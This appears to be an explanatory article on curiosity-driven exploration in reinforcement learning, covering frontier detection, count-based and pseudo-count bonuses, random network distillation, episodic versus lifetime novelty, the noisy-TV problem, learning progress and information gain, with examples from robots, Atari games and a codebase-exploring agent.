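# Curiosity-driven exploration in autonomous agents: finding unexplored regions, setting objectives and assigning scouts

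## What does it mean for an agent to explore on purpose?

Curiosity-driven exploration is a family of artificial intelligence methods for agents that must learn about their surroundings before they can act well in them. An agent here is any system that observes its situation, chooses an action and observes what follows, such as a robot, a program that plays a video game or a language model that runs commands on a computer. Its task space is everything it could visit, try or find out, such as rooms, game positions, files or hypotheses. At the start, the agent knows very little of that space.

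An agent explores on purpose when it identifies which parts of the task space it does not know, chooses some of them as targets, and decides how much effort to give each one. Without these steps, an agent that moves about will still discover something, but by accident. Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error.

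### States, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the agent is in a *state*, which for a robot might be its position and battery charge. It takes an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. The agent picks actions using a rule called its *policy*, which can specify one action for each state or give every action a probability.

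The agent's aim is to find the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come. Where a task has no natural end, the sum usually shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one, so much depends on how often the agent receives a non-zero reward. Barto (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that in many problems a non-zero reward arrives only after a long sequence of actions. Researchers call such rewards sparse.

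At every step, an agent can *exploit* what it knows by taking the action with the highest estimated return, or *explore* by taking another action to learn where it leads. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021), an agent that visits only a small part of its environment makes bad decisions because it knows too little, while one that keeps gathering information loses reward it could have collected. The right balance depends on the interaction budget, which is the number of actions, queries or experiments available. An agent with three actions left has little chance to use a discovery, but if it has three million left, even a slow search can lead to more reward than the agent gave up while searching.

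Delayed rewards make the choice between exploring and exploiting harder. A gambler at a row of slot machines sees the result of each pull immediately, but in a longer task the reward for an action may come much later. The agent's first estimates may then be unrepresentative, according to the textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation*. For example, a good first move can look bad if the agent follows it with nineteen poor ones.

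### Why random action fails when reward is rare

The simplest way to explore is to act at random some of the time. Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε, say one time in ten, and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. A survey by Amin and colleagues follows a 1992 classification by Sebastian Thrun, who called such methods undirected because, unlike directed methods, they use no knowledge about what the agent has explored. Undirected exploration is often good enough. The survey cites work from 1990 in which purely random exploration was sufficient for tasks with few states.

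In a corridor of 20 rooms, each room has two buttons. One opens the door to the next room and the other sends the agent back to the start, but the agent cannot tell in advance which is which. The only reward is behind the last door. An agent that presses buttons at random has to guess right 20 times in a row, which has a probability of (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. The average attempt lasts about two steps, so the agent takes roughly 2.1 million steps to reach its first reward. At one step per second, a robot would need 24 days, or 68 years if there were 30 rooms.

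Now suppose the agent recognises each room and remembers which button sent it back. It then makes at most one mistake per room. In the worst case, its failed attempts take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps and the successful one takes 20 more, for a total of 230.

| Rooms | Random agent: average steps to first reward | Agent with memory: most steps it can need |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 | 20 |
| 10 | 2,046 | 65 |
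| 20 | 2,097,150 | 230 |
| 30 | 2,147,483,646 | 495 |

The comparison makes the second agent's task easier by assuming that the rooms look different and that each button always does the same thing. But the left-hand figures double with every added room, so no plausible added difficulty for the second agent would close the gap.

Theorists use versions of this corridor as a standard test, under names such as "chain" and "combination lock". *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that a learner that does not adapt its exploration has to guess every correct action at once. The occasional randomness of ε-greedy does not help. As *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) explains, the agent has no reward information until it has reached the end once, so all actions look equally good and it acts at random.

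Small rewards along the way can make exploration harder. In an example from *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016), the agent earns 0.1 whenever it takes the backward action in the first room. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 soon learns to prefer that action, and from then on it steps forward out of the first room on only one move in twenty. *ReversedQ* (2026) uses a test with the same pattern, in which an agent can find the smaller of two rewards and settle for it. The environment has two locks, one worth 0.25 and the other worth 1.0, and a single wrong action rules out any reward for that attempt.

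Corridors of this kind are artificial, but the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* has much the same structure. The player moves between rooms and scores only by picking up an object or reaching an exit. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) describes such games as almost impossible for agents that rely on simple random exploration, although the same agents do well where nearly every action brings some reward.

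### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

One remedy is for the designer to add rewards by hand, such as a point for every metre the agent moves closer to the goal. Aubret and colleagues object that this usually takes expert knowledge and often causes unexpected errors. In navigation it can also be circular, because the designer must already know the shortest path to the goal, which the agent was meant to find, in order to reward real progress.

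The other remedy is to let the agent generate a reward of its own. *Extrinsic reward* is reward for the task the designer set. *Intrinsic reward* is reward the agent computes for itself, for novelty or for learning, whatever the task pays. In the corridor, an agent could award itself one point the first time it enters any room. The first reward is then one correct guess away instead of twenty, and so is the next one after it. In many systems the agent learns from the plain sum of the two:

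total reward = extrinsic reward + intrinsic reward

Barto builds his account on an idea he credits to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that the same mechanism can learn both to reach ordinary goals and to satisfy curiosity. To make an agent curious, a designer therefore has to design the signal but can leave the rest of the learning algorithm unchanged.

The line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward is less clear than their definitions suggest, and Barto calls a formal distinction elusive. Aubret and colleagues give the example of two students doing the same mathematics homework, one because it is interesting and the other for the grade. The distinction depends on the reason for acting, not on where the reward comes from. A robot's reward for recharging may come from a sensor inside its body, but it is still extrinsic if the designer added the reward to keep the robot running.

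The survey also offers a more technical test. An extrinsic reward is a fixed function of what happens in the environment, while an intrinsic reward depends on what the agent has already experienced, so a second visit to a room is worth less than the first. This usefully encourages the agent to move on from what it knows, but it also means that the reward changes as the agent learns to pursue it.

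### From Berlyne to Schmidhuber

Psychologists came up with the idea of intrinsic reward first. Clark Hull's influential theory of the 1940s and 1950s traced all behaviour to bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, or to things an animal had learned to associate with them. Several experiments did not fit this theory. Barto recounts that hungry rats sometimes explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating, that rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places, and that monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window.

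The psychologist Daniel Berlyne gave the best-known account of such behaviour, mainly in his 1960 book *Conflict, Arousal and Curiosity*. He argued that exploration appears too soon after birth to be a by-product of hunger or fear. He thought it was triggered by the novelty, surprise or complexity of a stimulus, and that moderate amounts attract most because the stimulus then resembles something familiar but differs enough to be interesting. Later work supports this preference for moderate amounts in people, but the evidence for other animals is thinner. *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques* cites studies in which adults were most curious about trivia questions of middling uncertainty and infants attended most to sequences of middling complexity.

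Berlyne also separated two types of exploration, which *A Japan-origin motivational framework for diversive and specific curiosity* summarises. Diversive exploration is a search for anything new, prompted by boredom, while specific exploration is an attempt to settle a particular uncertainty. An agent that explores on purpose mostly does the second. *Curiosity-driven exploration* (Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, 2023) reports that neuroscientists have no single accepted definition of curiosity but increasingly agree that curious behaviour is not directed at a goal. This conflicts with the idea of exploring on purpose mostly in wording, because "not directed at a goal" here means that the behaviour does not serve some outside task. An agent can still have a definite target, such as the room at the end of a hallway, without any task that requires it to go there.

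Schmidhuber turned curiosity into an algorithm. His agents contained a *world model*, which learned to predict what the environment would do next. In his first design, the agent received reward whenever the model's prediction was wrong, so it would seek out situations the model could not predict. As the model improved there, the agent would receive less reward, become "bored" and go elsewhere.

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) described a flaw in his own design. An agent rewarded for its model's errors would keep collecting reward from random events forever, because no model can predict them. He revised the agent so that it earned reward when the model became more reliable. He reported a test in an artificial world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly regular, and measured the model's squared error on the regular reactions alone. With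 curiosity, that error fell up to ten times faster than with random search, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where it could still learn something.

The "up to" in that result marks a best case, and the test was modest, using a 100-state world and comparing the method only with random search. The experiment still showed that an agent can direct its own exploration by estimating how much it could learn.

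Schmidhuber's agent explored in order to predict. Barto prefers a purpose he takes from a 1959 paper by the psychologist Robert White, which is to give the agent *competence*, a broad stock of skills it can reuse when a specific problem turns up. A robot that explores for prediction can leave a door alone once it knows how the door swings, but one that explores for competence has to practise until it can open the door.

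### Three steps: detect, set objectives, allocate

Schmidhuber noted that an exploring agent can waste time both on parts of the world that its model already predicts well and on parts where the model is unlikely to improve. His agent avoided both through its reward alone, without listing places to go. Many other agents explicitly choose where to explore, in three steps.

1. The agent detects what is unexplored. It compares what it has covered with what it could cover and locates the *frontier*, the boundary between the two.
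2. It turns some of what lies beyond the frontier into *objectives*. An objective is a specific target, such as a place to reach, a skill to master or a question to answer.
3. It allocates effort. It divides the interaction budget among the objectives and, if it has several *scouts* (robots, processes or sub-agents that it can send to gather information), decides which scout goes where.

The scouts' findings change the picture in the first step, and the cycle starts again.

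Suppose two robots have to map one floor of an office building. They have scanned the entrance hall and the first stretch of a corridor. On their shared map, known floor meets unknown space in two places, a doorway four metres away and the far end of the corridor, thirty metres away. These places make up the frontier, and they give the robots two objectives, to look through the doorway and to reach the end of the corridor. The doorway is closer, but the mapped walls leave room for little more than a cupboard behind it. The corridor could lead to half the floor. Each robot has enough battery charge to travel 200 metres. They send one scout down the corridor while the other checks the doorway and then follows. The first scout finds four more doors and the second finds a cupboard, so the frontier moves to the four doors.

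A software agent that has to learn an unfamiliar codebase goes through the same cycle. Suppose the codebase is a company's billing program, with 400 files and a fault that the agent must later repair. Unlike the robots, the agent can list its whole territory in a second, but it then knows only the files' names and almost nothing about what they do. It has read twelve files, which call functions in nine others it has not opened, and it has not run any of the program's tests. Its frontier therefore lies where code it has read refers to code it has not read, and where it has read code but not seen it run.

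"Read the other 388 files" would be a poor objective, because the agent could use up its whole budget and still not understand the program. Better objectives are questions whose answers it can check, such as where the program calculates tax or what happens when a payment fails. The agent can predict the result of a test, run the test and see whether it was right. If it has 200 commands and three sub-agents, it might assign most of both to the question about failed payments, because more of the program depends on the answer. Distance mattered a lot for the robots but hardly matters here, because one file is as quick to open as another. Noise is a problem, because an agent that treats every surprise as a discovery will keep rerunning a test that passes and fails at random.

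The robots can tell they have finished exploring when walls close off the map on every side. The software agent has no similar sign, because there is always another function to read or another input to try, so it has to decide when it knows enough to begin the repair.

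## How does an agent find out what it has not yet explored?

An agent cannot list places it has never come across, but it can record what it has observed and look for gaps in the record. On a map, the gaps are the edges where the explored area meets unknown space. Video games and large programs usually come without a map, so the agent has to estimate how familiar each situation is. This estimate depends heavily on which situations the agent treats as the same.

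### Frontiers on maps and graphs

Many robots record their surroundings on an *occupancy grid*, which divides the floor into small square cells and stores an estimated probability that each cell contains something solid. Every reading from the robot's distance sensor raises or lowers the probability for the cells it covers. In 1997 Brian Yamauchi proposed that a robot explore by driving to the frontiers on this grid.

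Suppose a robot has mapped the area below in cells 25 cm wide. A dot stands for a free cell, # for an occupied one and ? for an unknown one.

```
     1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
A    #  #  #  #  #  #  ?  ?
B    #  .  .  .  .  .  ?  ?
C    #  .  .  .  .  .  ?  ?
D    #  .  .  .  .  .  ?  ?
E    #  #  #  .  #  #  ?  ?
F    ?  ?  ?  ?  ?  ?  ?  ?
```

The robot finds its next destination in four steps.

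1. It marks every cell. A cell counts as occupied if its probability is above a threshold, say 0.8, and as free if it is lower. Cells that the sensor has not covered stay unknown.
2. It picks out the free cells that share a side with an unknown cell. Here these are B6, C6, D6 and E4.
3. It groups the frontier cells that touch each other. B6, C6 and D6 form one group, and E4 is on its own.
4. It drops the groups that are too small. A robot 50 cm wide cannot fit through the one-cell gap at E4, so it keeps only the group in column 6.

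The robot then drives to C6, the middle of the remaining group, scans again, and repeats the steps on the larger map. The website *Frontier-Based Exploration* describes a Nomad 200 robot that used this method to explore a real office.

The robot can run out of reachable frontiers while some cells are still unknown. In the example, if the scan from C6 shows a solid wall in column 7, the robot has finished, although it still does not know what lies beyond the gap at E4.

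The same idea works on a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links. The frontier is then the unvisited nodes that visited nodes link to. Suppose page A of a website links to B and C, and B links to C and D. After an agent opens A and then B, its frontier is C and D. In a game, the agent often cannot tell where an action leads until it tries it, so the frontier consists of untried actions in states it has visited.

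A graph frontier leaves out any node that the agent has not yet found a link to. If no visited page links to page E, the agent has no sign that E exists. The robot's grid avoids this problem because it has a place for every cell before the robot has seen it.

### Counting visits

A frontier only separates what the agent has visited from what it has not, and one visit may teach it very little. An agent that has tried an unreliable door once does not know how often the door opens. Counting visits gives a more gradual measure, which the agent can turn into an intrinsic reward:

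bonus = β/√N

N is the number of times the agent has visited the state, and β sets how much the bonus matters compared with extrinsic reward. With β at 1, the bonus is 1 after one visit, 0.5 after four and 0.1 after a hundred.

The square root comes from statistics, where the uncertainty of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A bonus of β/N would fall to 0.01β after a hundred visits, so the agent might leave before it had enough evidence. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2009 proof that no bonus shrinking that fast can guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

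Counting works well as long as states repeat, but in video games they rarely repeat exactly. An Atari screen has 210 × 160 pixels, and if a single enemy moves one step to the left, the screen counts as a new state. Nearly every screen then has a count of zero, so the agent cannot use counts to tell a new room from a slightly different view of an old one.

### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the exact count with an estimate that similar states share. Their agent trains a *density model*, which assigns a probability to any screen based on all the screens so far. For each screen it encounters, the agent records the model's probability before training on that screen (ρ) and immediately after (ρ′). Training raises the probability by a large proportion if the screen is unlike earlier ones, but hardly changes it if the model has already trained on many similar screens.

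To turn this change into a count, suppose the model's probabilities came from ordinary counting, with N sightings of the screen among n observations. One more sighting would add 1 to both numbers:

ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

The agent knows ρ and ρ′ but not N or n. The first equation gives n = N/ρ, and substituting that into the second gives the *pseudo-count*:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the model gives a screen a probability of 0.02 before the observation and 0.0297 after it. The pseudo-count is 0.02 × 0.9703 / 0.0097, or about 2. This matches real counting, since 2 sightings in 100 give 0.02 and 3 in 101 give 0.0297. If the probability had risen only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count would be about 196. A low probability alone therefore does not show that a screen is new, because the agent may have seen it many times among a huge number of others.

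The formula makes sense only if seeing a screen never lowers the probability the model assigns to it. Otherwise, the count becomes negative. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) adds that the model must learn more slowly over time. Real counting works the same way, because one more sighting changes a proportion less when there are already many observations.

Bellemare and colleagues checked their estimates on the game *Freeway*, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and rose with later crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-count was correctly higher for the start, but both pseudo-counts were much smaller than the real numbers and in a different ratio,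 so they are better understood as a measure of familiarity than as a count of visits.

That was enough to improve exploration in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The first level has 24 rooms, most of which earlier agents never reached. Within 50 million frames, an agent with the bonus learned to pass consistently through 15 of them.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a way to measure familiarity without a density model. Their method, usually shortened to RND, uses two neural networks. The *target* network has random settings that never change, and it converts each observation x into a list of numbers, f(x). The *predictor* network trains on the agent's observations to produce the same list. The intrinsic reward is the squared difference between the two outputs:

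bonus = ‖predictor(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's numbers are arbitrary, but they are useful because the predictor learns to match them on observations like those it has trained on and does worse on others. In a test with images of handwritten digits, Burda and colleagues trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit it trained on, the smaller its error on new images of it.

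A prediction can be wrong because the predictor had too little similar training data, the outcome is random, the predictor lacks information or capacity, or its training failed. Only the first of these shows that something is unexplored. Random outcomes cause the noisy-TV problem in agents that predict what happens next. RND avoids this because its target, f(x), is a fixed function of what the agent sees now. Burda and colleagues also chose a predictor that could in principle copy the target exactly, though its training can still fail.

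A predictor that can copy the target exactly might eventually do so everywhere, and then even places the agent had never seen would earn no bonus. The digit test suggests that ordinary training methods do not generalise that far.

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with the RND bonus reached a mean score of 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without it and 4,753 for an average human player. One run visited all 24 rooms of the first level. Agents trained on the bonus alone consistently found more than half of the rooms. Burda and colleagues believed RND was the first method to beat the average human at the game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Other methods have since scored far higher.

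In the game *Pitfall!*, agents trained with RND found no positive reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents that had collected all the points they knew how to get would jump back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that the bonus for such dangerous moments stays high because they are hard to reach and therefore remain rare in the agent's experience.

RND also failed to encourage long plans. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To finish the level, agents have to leave two easy doors shut and save their keys for the last two. They rarely did this, because the bonus for what lay behind the last doors did not make up for the points they lost by waiting.

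### Novelty within an episode and over a lifetime

Reinforcement learning usually divides experience into *episodes*, such as single attempts at a game. *Lifetime novelty* compares a state with everything the agent has experienced in training, as the counts and RND described above do. *Episodic novelty* compares it only with the current episode, so the agent starts each episode with an empty record.

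With a lifetime novelty bonus, the agent eventually stops being rewarded for entering familiar rooms, so it has less reason to pass through them to reach unexplored territory. An episodic bonus rewards the first visit to each room in every attempt, so the agent keeps passing through familiar rooms. But it gives the same bonus for a room the agent has seen a thousand times as for one it has never seen.

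*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compared lifetime and episodic bonuses on small dungeon games. In the first game, the agent had to cross a row of rooms with lava walls, and it earned a reward only at the goal. In the second, it had to search several corridors for the exit. The lifetime bonus was 1/√N for each position on the map. The episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit to a position in an episode and 0 after that. The table gives the mean reward over five training runs, where a score near 1 means the agent almost always reached the goal. Without any bonus, scores were close to 0.

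| Game | Lifetime bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Lava rooms, always the same map | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Lava rooms, 3 maps | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Lava rooms, 5 maps | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| Lava rooms, 10 maps | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Lava rooms, a new map every episode | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Corridors, always the same map | 0.96 | 0.10 |

The lifetime bonus failed as the number of maps grew because the agent counted visits by position. After it had visited the top-left corner of many maps, it received almost no bonus for visiting that corner of a new map, even though the corner contained something different.

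In the corridors, the episodic bonus failed for the opposite reason. If every corridor is equally long, each one earns the same bonus in every episode, so the agent has no reason to try another after reaching a dead end. A lifetime bonus runs out in the first corridor, so the agent moves on to the next. The episodic agent did not fail every time, however. Its average was 0.10, but results varied widely between runs.

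Combining the two can offset their weaknesses. Henaff and colleagues multiplied them and found that performance held up better across both kinds of setting. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, had already built an agent on a similar product:

bonus = episodic novelty × lifetime factor

The agent calculates episodic novelty by comparing the current state with the most similar states in its memory of the episode. The lifetime factor comes from the RND error and lies between 1 and 5. A state thoroughly familiar from earlier episodes therefore keeps its full episodic bonus, and one that is new to the agent can earn up to five times as much.

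This agent was the first to score in *Pitfall!* without demonstrations, hand-made features or control over the game's state. It averaged about 8,400 points and explored an average of 46 rooms per episode. But the lifetime factor did not help in every game. In a simpler version of the agent, removing it cut the mean score on *Montezuma's Revenge* from 8,700 to 3,000 but raised the score on *Pitfall!* from 9,400 to 15,200. Results on *Pitfall!* varied a lot between runs. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest that one reason for the difference is the running timer in *Pitfall!*, because its changing digits make the screen look new even when the player stands still.

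### Which states count as the same?

The timer illustrates a problem that affects every method so far. To decide whether a state is new, an agent needs a rule for which differences matter. If the rule is too fine, every state counts as new, and the agent can collect novelty without going anywhere. If it is too coarse, the agent treats unexplored places as familiar. The robot's grid can be too coarse in this way. With cells a metre wide, a doorway can share a cell with the wall beside it, and if the robot marks that cell as occupied, it misses the frontier behind the door.

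Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built an extreme case of the first error, a maze in which every piece of wall changes colour at random at each step, so the agent almost never sees the same picture twice. Agents that used RND learned to avoid hitting the walls, which ended the episode, but could then earn novelty rewards by stepping back and forth between two positions.

The remedy was to train a network to work out, from two consecutive screens, which action the agent had taken between them. Wall colours don't help with that task, so the network learns to ignore them and keep what the agent can influence, such as its position. When novelty was measured on this network's output, the agent followed each branch of the maze to the end before turning back. The method can miss delayed effects, such as a switch opening a gate ten steps later, because two consecutive screens don't show the connection.

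*#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2016) shows how much depends on the rule for grouping screens, even when the counting method stays the same. Its agents convert each screen into a short code of ones and zeros and count how often each code occurs. To make the code, the program calculates random weighted sums of the screen's features and keeps only whether each sum is positive or negative, so similar screens usually share a code. Longer codes separate screens more finely. Eight digits allow 256 codes, and 32 digits allow more than four billion.

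One agent coded the raw pixels of the screen, another a fixed simplification of the image, and a third the features that a neural network had learned from the agent's own screens. The table shows average scores after 50 million steps.

| What the agent counts | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Venture* | *Solaris* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no bonus) | 0 | 121 | 2,758 |
| Codes from raw pixels | 0 | 263 | 2,897 |
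| Codes from a simplified image | 238 | 616 | 1,201 |
| Codes from learned features | 75 | 445 | 4,467 |

The simplified image was the best of the three rules in two of the three games and the worst in *Solaris*, where the agent did less than half as well as it did with no bonus.

Knowledge of the game can make a much bigger difference. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes Go-Explore, an algorithm that keeps an archive of situations it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. It groups similar situations into cells and treats a situation as new only if its cell is not yet in the archive. The general version shrinks each screen to a small, coarse picture, and screens that shrink to the same picture share a cell. This version averaged 43,791 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Defining the cells by room, position, level and keys instead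 raised the average to 1,731,645.

The better cells account for only part of that fortyfold gain. Once cells have positions, the algorithm can also prioritise those with unvisited neighbours, as a robot prioritises cells at the edge of its map. Ecoffet and colleagues report that this greatly improved performance in the game. Designers can supply such features only if they already know what matters in the task space, which is easy for a game with rooms and keys but much harder for a setting they have not explored.

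An agent can also adjust the rule as it explores. Go-Explore regularly resets how much it shrinks the screen, using a formula that penalises having too many or too few cells. *Time-Myopic Go-Explore* (2023) argues that shrinking images is still a poor basis for the rule, because two screens that look alike when small may be far apart in the game, and proposes learning the representation instead.

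The right rule also depends on whether novelty is episodic or lifetime. In the lava rooms with a new map every episode, Henaff and colleagues found that the lifetime bonus scored 0.00 when they counted positions and 0.99 when they counted the text messages that the game displays. Unlike a position, a message usually means the same thing on every map.

### Frontiers in code, websites and literature

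An agent that works with text can't shrink an image to decide what counts as new, so it needs another method. *Exploration Based Language Learning for Text-Based Games* (2020) adapts Go-Explore to games in which the player reads descriptions and types commands. The program converts each word of a description into a list of numbers, adds the lists together and attaches the score so far to form a cell. Because addition ignores word order, "a lamp on a table" and "a table on a lamp" fall into the same cell if the scores are equal.

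In a codebase, the frontier depends on what the agent uses as nodes. If it uses whole files, it may read the first 50 lines of a 3,000-line file, mark the file as visited and overlook the rest. If it treats every function with every possible input as a separate node, the frontier never shrinks.

A useful middle level is the branch, a point where the program does one thing or another depending on a condition. Existing tools record which branches run during a test. The agent that has to repair the billing program could run all the tests and find that none of them reaches the branch for refunds in a foreign currency, which gives it a precise gap to investigate. But a branch can run without the agent understanding it, and the record cannot reveal a branch that nobody wrote, such as a missing check for negative invoices.

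A website's pages and links already form a graph, but a crawler must still decide which pages count as the same place. An online calendar with a "next month" link can produce new pages forever, and a crawler that treats every address as a new place will keep following them. Treating all pages with the same layout as one place avoids this, but the crawler may then skip the only product page with a safety warning. Pages that appear only after someone fills in a search form may never enter the frontier, because no link leads to them.

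In a research literature, the nodes are papers and the links are citations. An agent can follow a paper's references back to older work and look up later papers that cite it. It may still miss a group of researchers who study the same question under another name and do not cite the papers it has found. Its frontier can then be empty while much of the topic remains unread. People who test agents can avoid this problem by preparing a list of checkpoints and measuring how many the agent reaches, but an agent exploring on its own has no such list.

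An agent can estimate how much it has missed by comparing two separate searches. Ecologists use this technique, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose one search finds 60 relevant papers, another finds 50, and 30 papers appear in both. The first search has found 30 of the second search's 50 papers, or 60 per cent. If it has also found 60 per cent of all relevant papers, there are about 100 in total. The two searches together have found 80, so about 20 are still missing. The calculation assumes that the searches are independent. If both use the same vocabulary, they will tend to miss the same papers, and the estimate will be too low.

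## How does it tell what can be learned from what is only noise?

Measuring familiarity shows an agent where it has little experience, but not whether more experience there would teach it anything. A die is as hard to predict after a thousand rolls as after ten, while an unfamiliar tool may make sense after a few tries. To tell noise from what it can learn, the agent has to compare its predictions with what happens.

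### Prediction error as a reward

Schmidhuber's first curious agent earned reward for wrong predictions. An agent of this kind trains a *forward model*, which takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. The intrinsic reward is the prediction error:

reward = ‖predicted next state − actual next state‖²

As Schmidhuber soon saw, random events would reward such an agent forever.

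*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes the flaw more precisely by defining the reward in general as *surprisal*, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. Once the model has learned that a door always opens, p is 1 and the reward is 0. If a television jumps to one of 100 equally likely channels, p is 1/100 and the reward is about 4.6 every time, even if the model is perfect. An agent with a perfect model would therefore seek out the most random thing it could find, which is known as the noisy-TV problem.

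The source need not be truly random. A traffic light on a fixed timer looks random to an agent that cannot see the timer.

### Ignoring what the agent cannot influence

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, describe an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. If it tries to predict every pixel, it will stay curious about the leaves forever, even though they don't affect it. They wanted the agent to predict only what it controls or what can affect it, such as another driver's car.

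Their *intrinsic curiosity module* trains two networks together.

1. The inverse model works out which action the agent took between two screens, like the network that ignored the changing wall colours in *Never Give Up*. To do so, it converts the screens into two short lists of numbers, or features, φ(s) and φ(s′).
2. The forward model takes φ(s) and the action, and predicts φ(s′).

The reward is the forward model's error on the features, multiplied by a constant η that sets its size:

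reward = (η/2) ‖predicted φ(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a 3D game with nine rooms, where the agent earned one point for finding a vest. When the shortest route to the vest was 270 steps, both the agent with the module and a version that predicted raw pixels learned the task. The researchers then filled 40 per cent of the agent's view with white noise. The agent with the module still scored perfectly, while the pixel version struggled. On a 350-step route without noise, the module succeeded in about two-thirds of the runs and the pixel version in none, though the researchers ran each agent only three times.

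The module does not fully meet its aim. An agent can guess its own action without representing another driver's car, so the features may omit something that could hit the agent. Burda and colleagues likewise argue more generally that such features may leave out important things the agent cannot immediately affect.

### When the agent holds the remote control

The agent had no control over the white noise in that test. Burda and colleagues tried the harder case, where the agent can trigger the noise, in another nine-room maze with a reward only at the goal. Agents with a prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning became drastically slower, including for agents that used features from an inverse model.

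The inverse model doesn't help here because pressing the button changes the picture. To recognise the button press, the network must represent what is on the screen, so the forward model has to predict a channel that is unpredictable. The software agent with the unreliable test has the same problem, because its own command produces each new surprise.

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes the agent in this experiment as switching channels forever. But Burda and colleagues report that in long enough runs, their agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently despite the television.

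Random network distillation can reward watching noise even though it does not predict the next screen, because each burst of white noise is a new image. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent carried a television through a maze and could watch it at any time, and its bonus was highest when it did. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) used a television the agent could not control. An agent with the distillation bonus spent two to four times as long in the television's room as one trained to pursue a goal. The television harmed task performance less than those figures suggest, lowering the two agents' success rates by about 11 and 8 per cent.

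One remedy is to estimate how much of the prediction error is noise and discount it. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), a television that agents could switch on hardly affected those that discounted noise, whereas agents rewarded for plain prediction error visited far fewer states. The other main remedies replace prediction error with a signal that should fall to zero once there is nothing left to learn.

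### Learning progress

Learning progress is the rate at which the error falls. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, describe the change as a move from what surprises the agent to what it is coming to understand. In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner built a robot system that compared two averages:

progress = average error in an earlier period − average error in the latest period

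Their system kept a separate record of errors for each region of the robot's experience. With only one record, a robot could watch something random for a while and then turn to something easy, and the drop in error would look like learning.

Schmidhuber later defined progress in terms of compression. A good model of past events makes the record of them shorter, because the agent has to store only what the model gets wrong. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, write his measure as

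progress = C(history, old model) − C(history, new model)

where C is the length of the record. If the old model needs 1,000 bits to describe the agent's history and the new one needs 900, the agent earns 100. White noise earns nothing in the long run, since no model can shorten it. Both models describe the same history, so the agent cannot gain by switching to an easier activity.

Learning progress is hard to measure reliably because it is a small difference between two noisy numbers. Suppose the errors on a random activity, such as predicting die rolls, average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the agent compares averages of five tries each, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.19, and about one comparison in six will show progress of at least that much where there is none. Averaging 50 tries each reduces the standard deviation to 0.06, but the agent then needs 100 tries on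 an activity it cannot learn.

A learnable skill may also show no progress at first. If the error begins to fall only after 200 attempts, an agent that checks after 50 will give up on the skill. For agents that learn from images, Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure progress.

### Information gain

Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how its environment works. An agent that uses it has to hold several possible explanations at once and give each a probability. The total reward in VIME is

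total reward = extrinsic reward + η × D(new beliefs ‖ old beliefs)

D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. To calculate it, the agent multiplies each explanation's new probability by log(new/old) and adds up the results.

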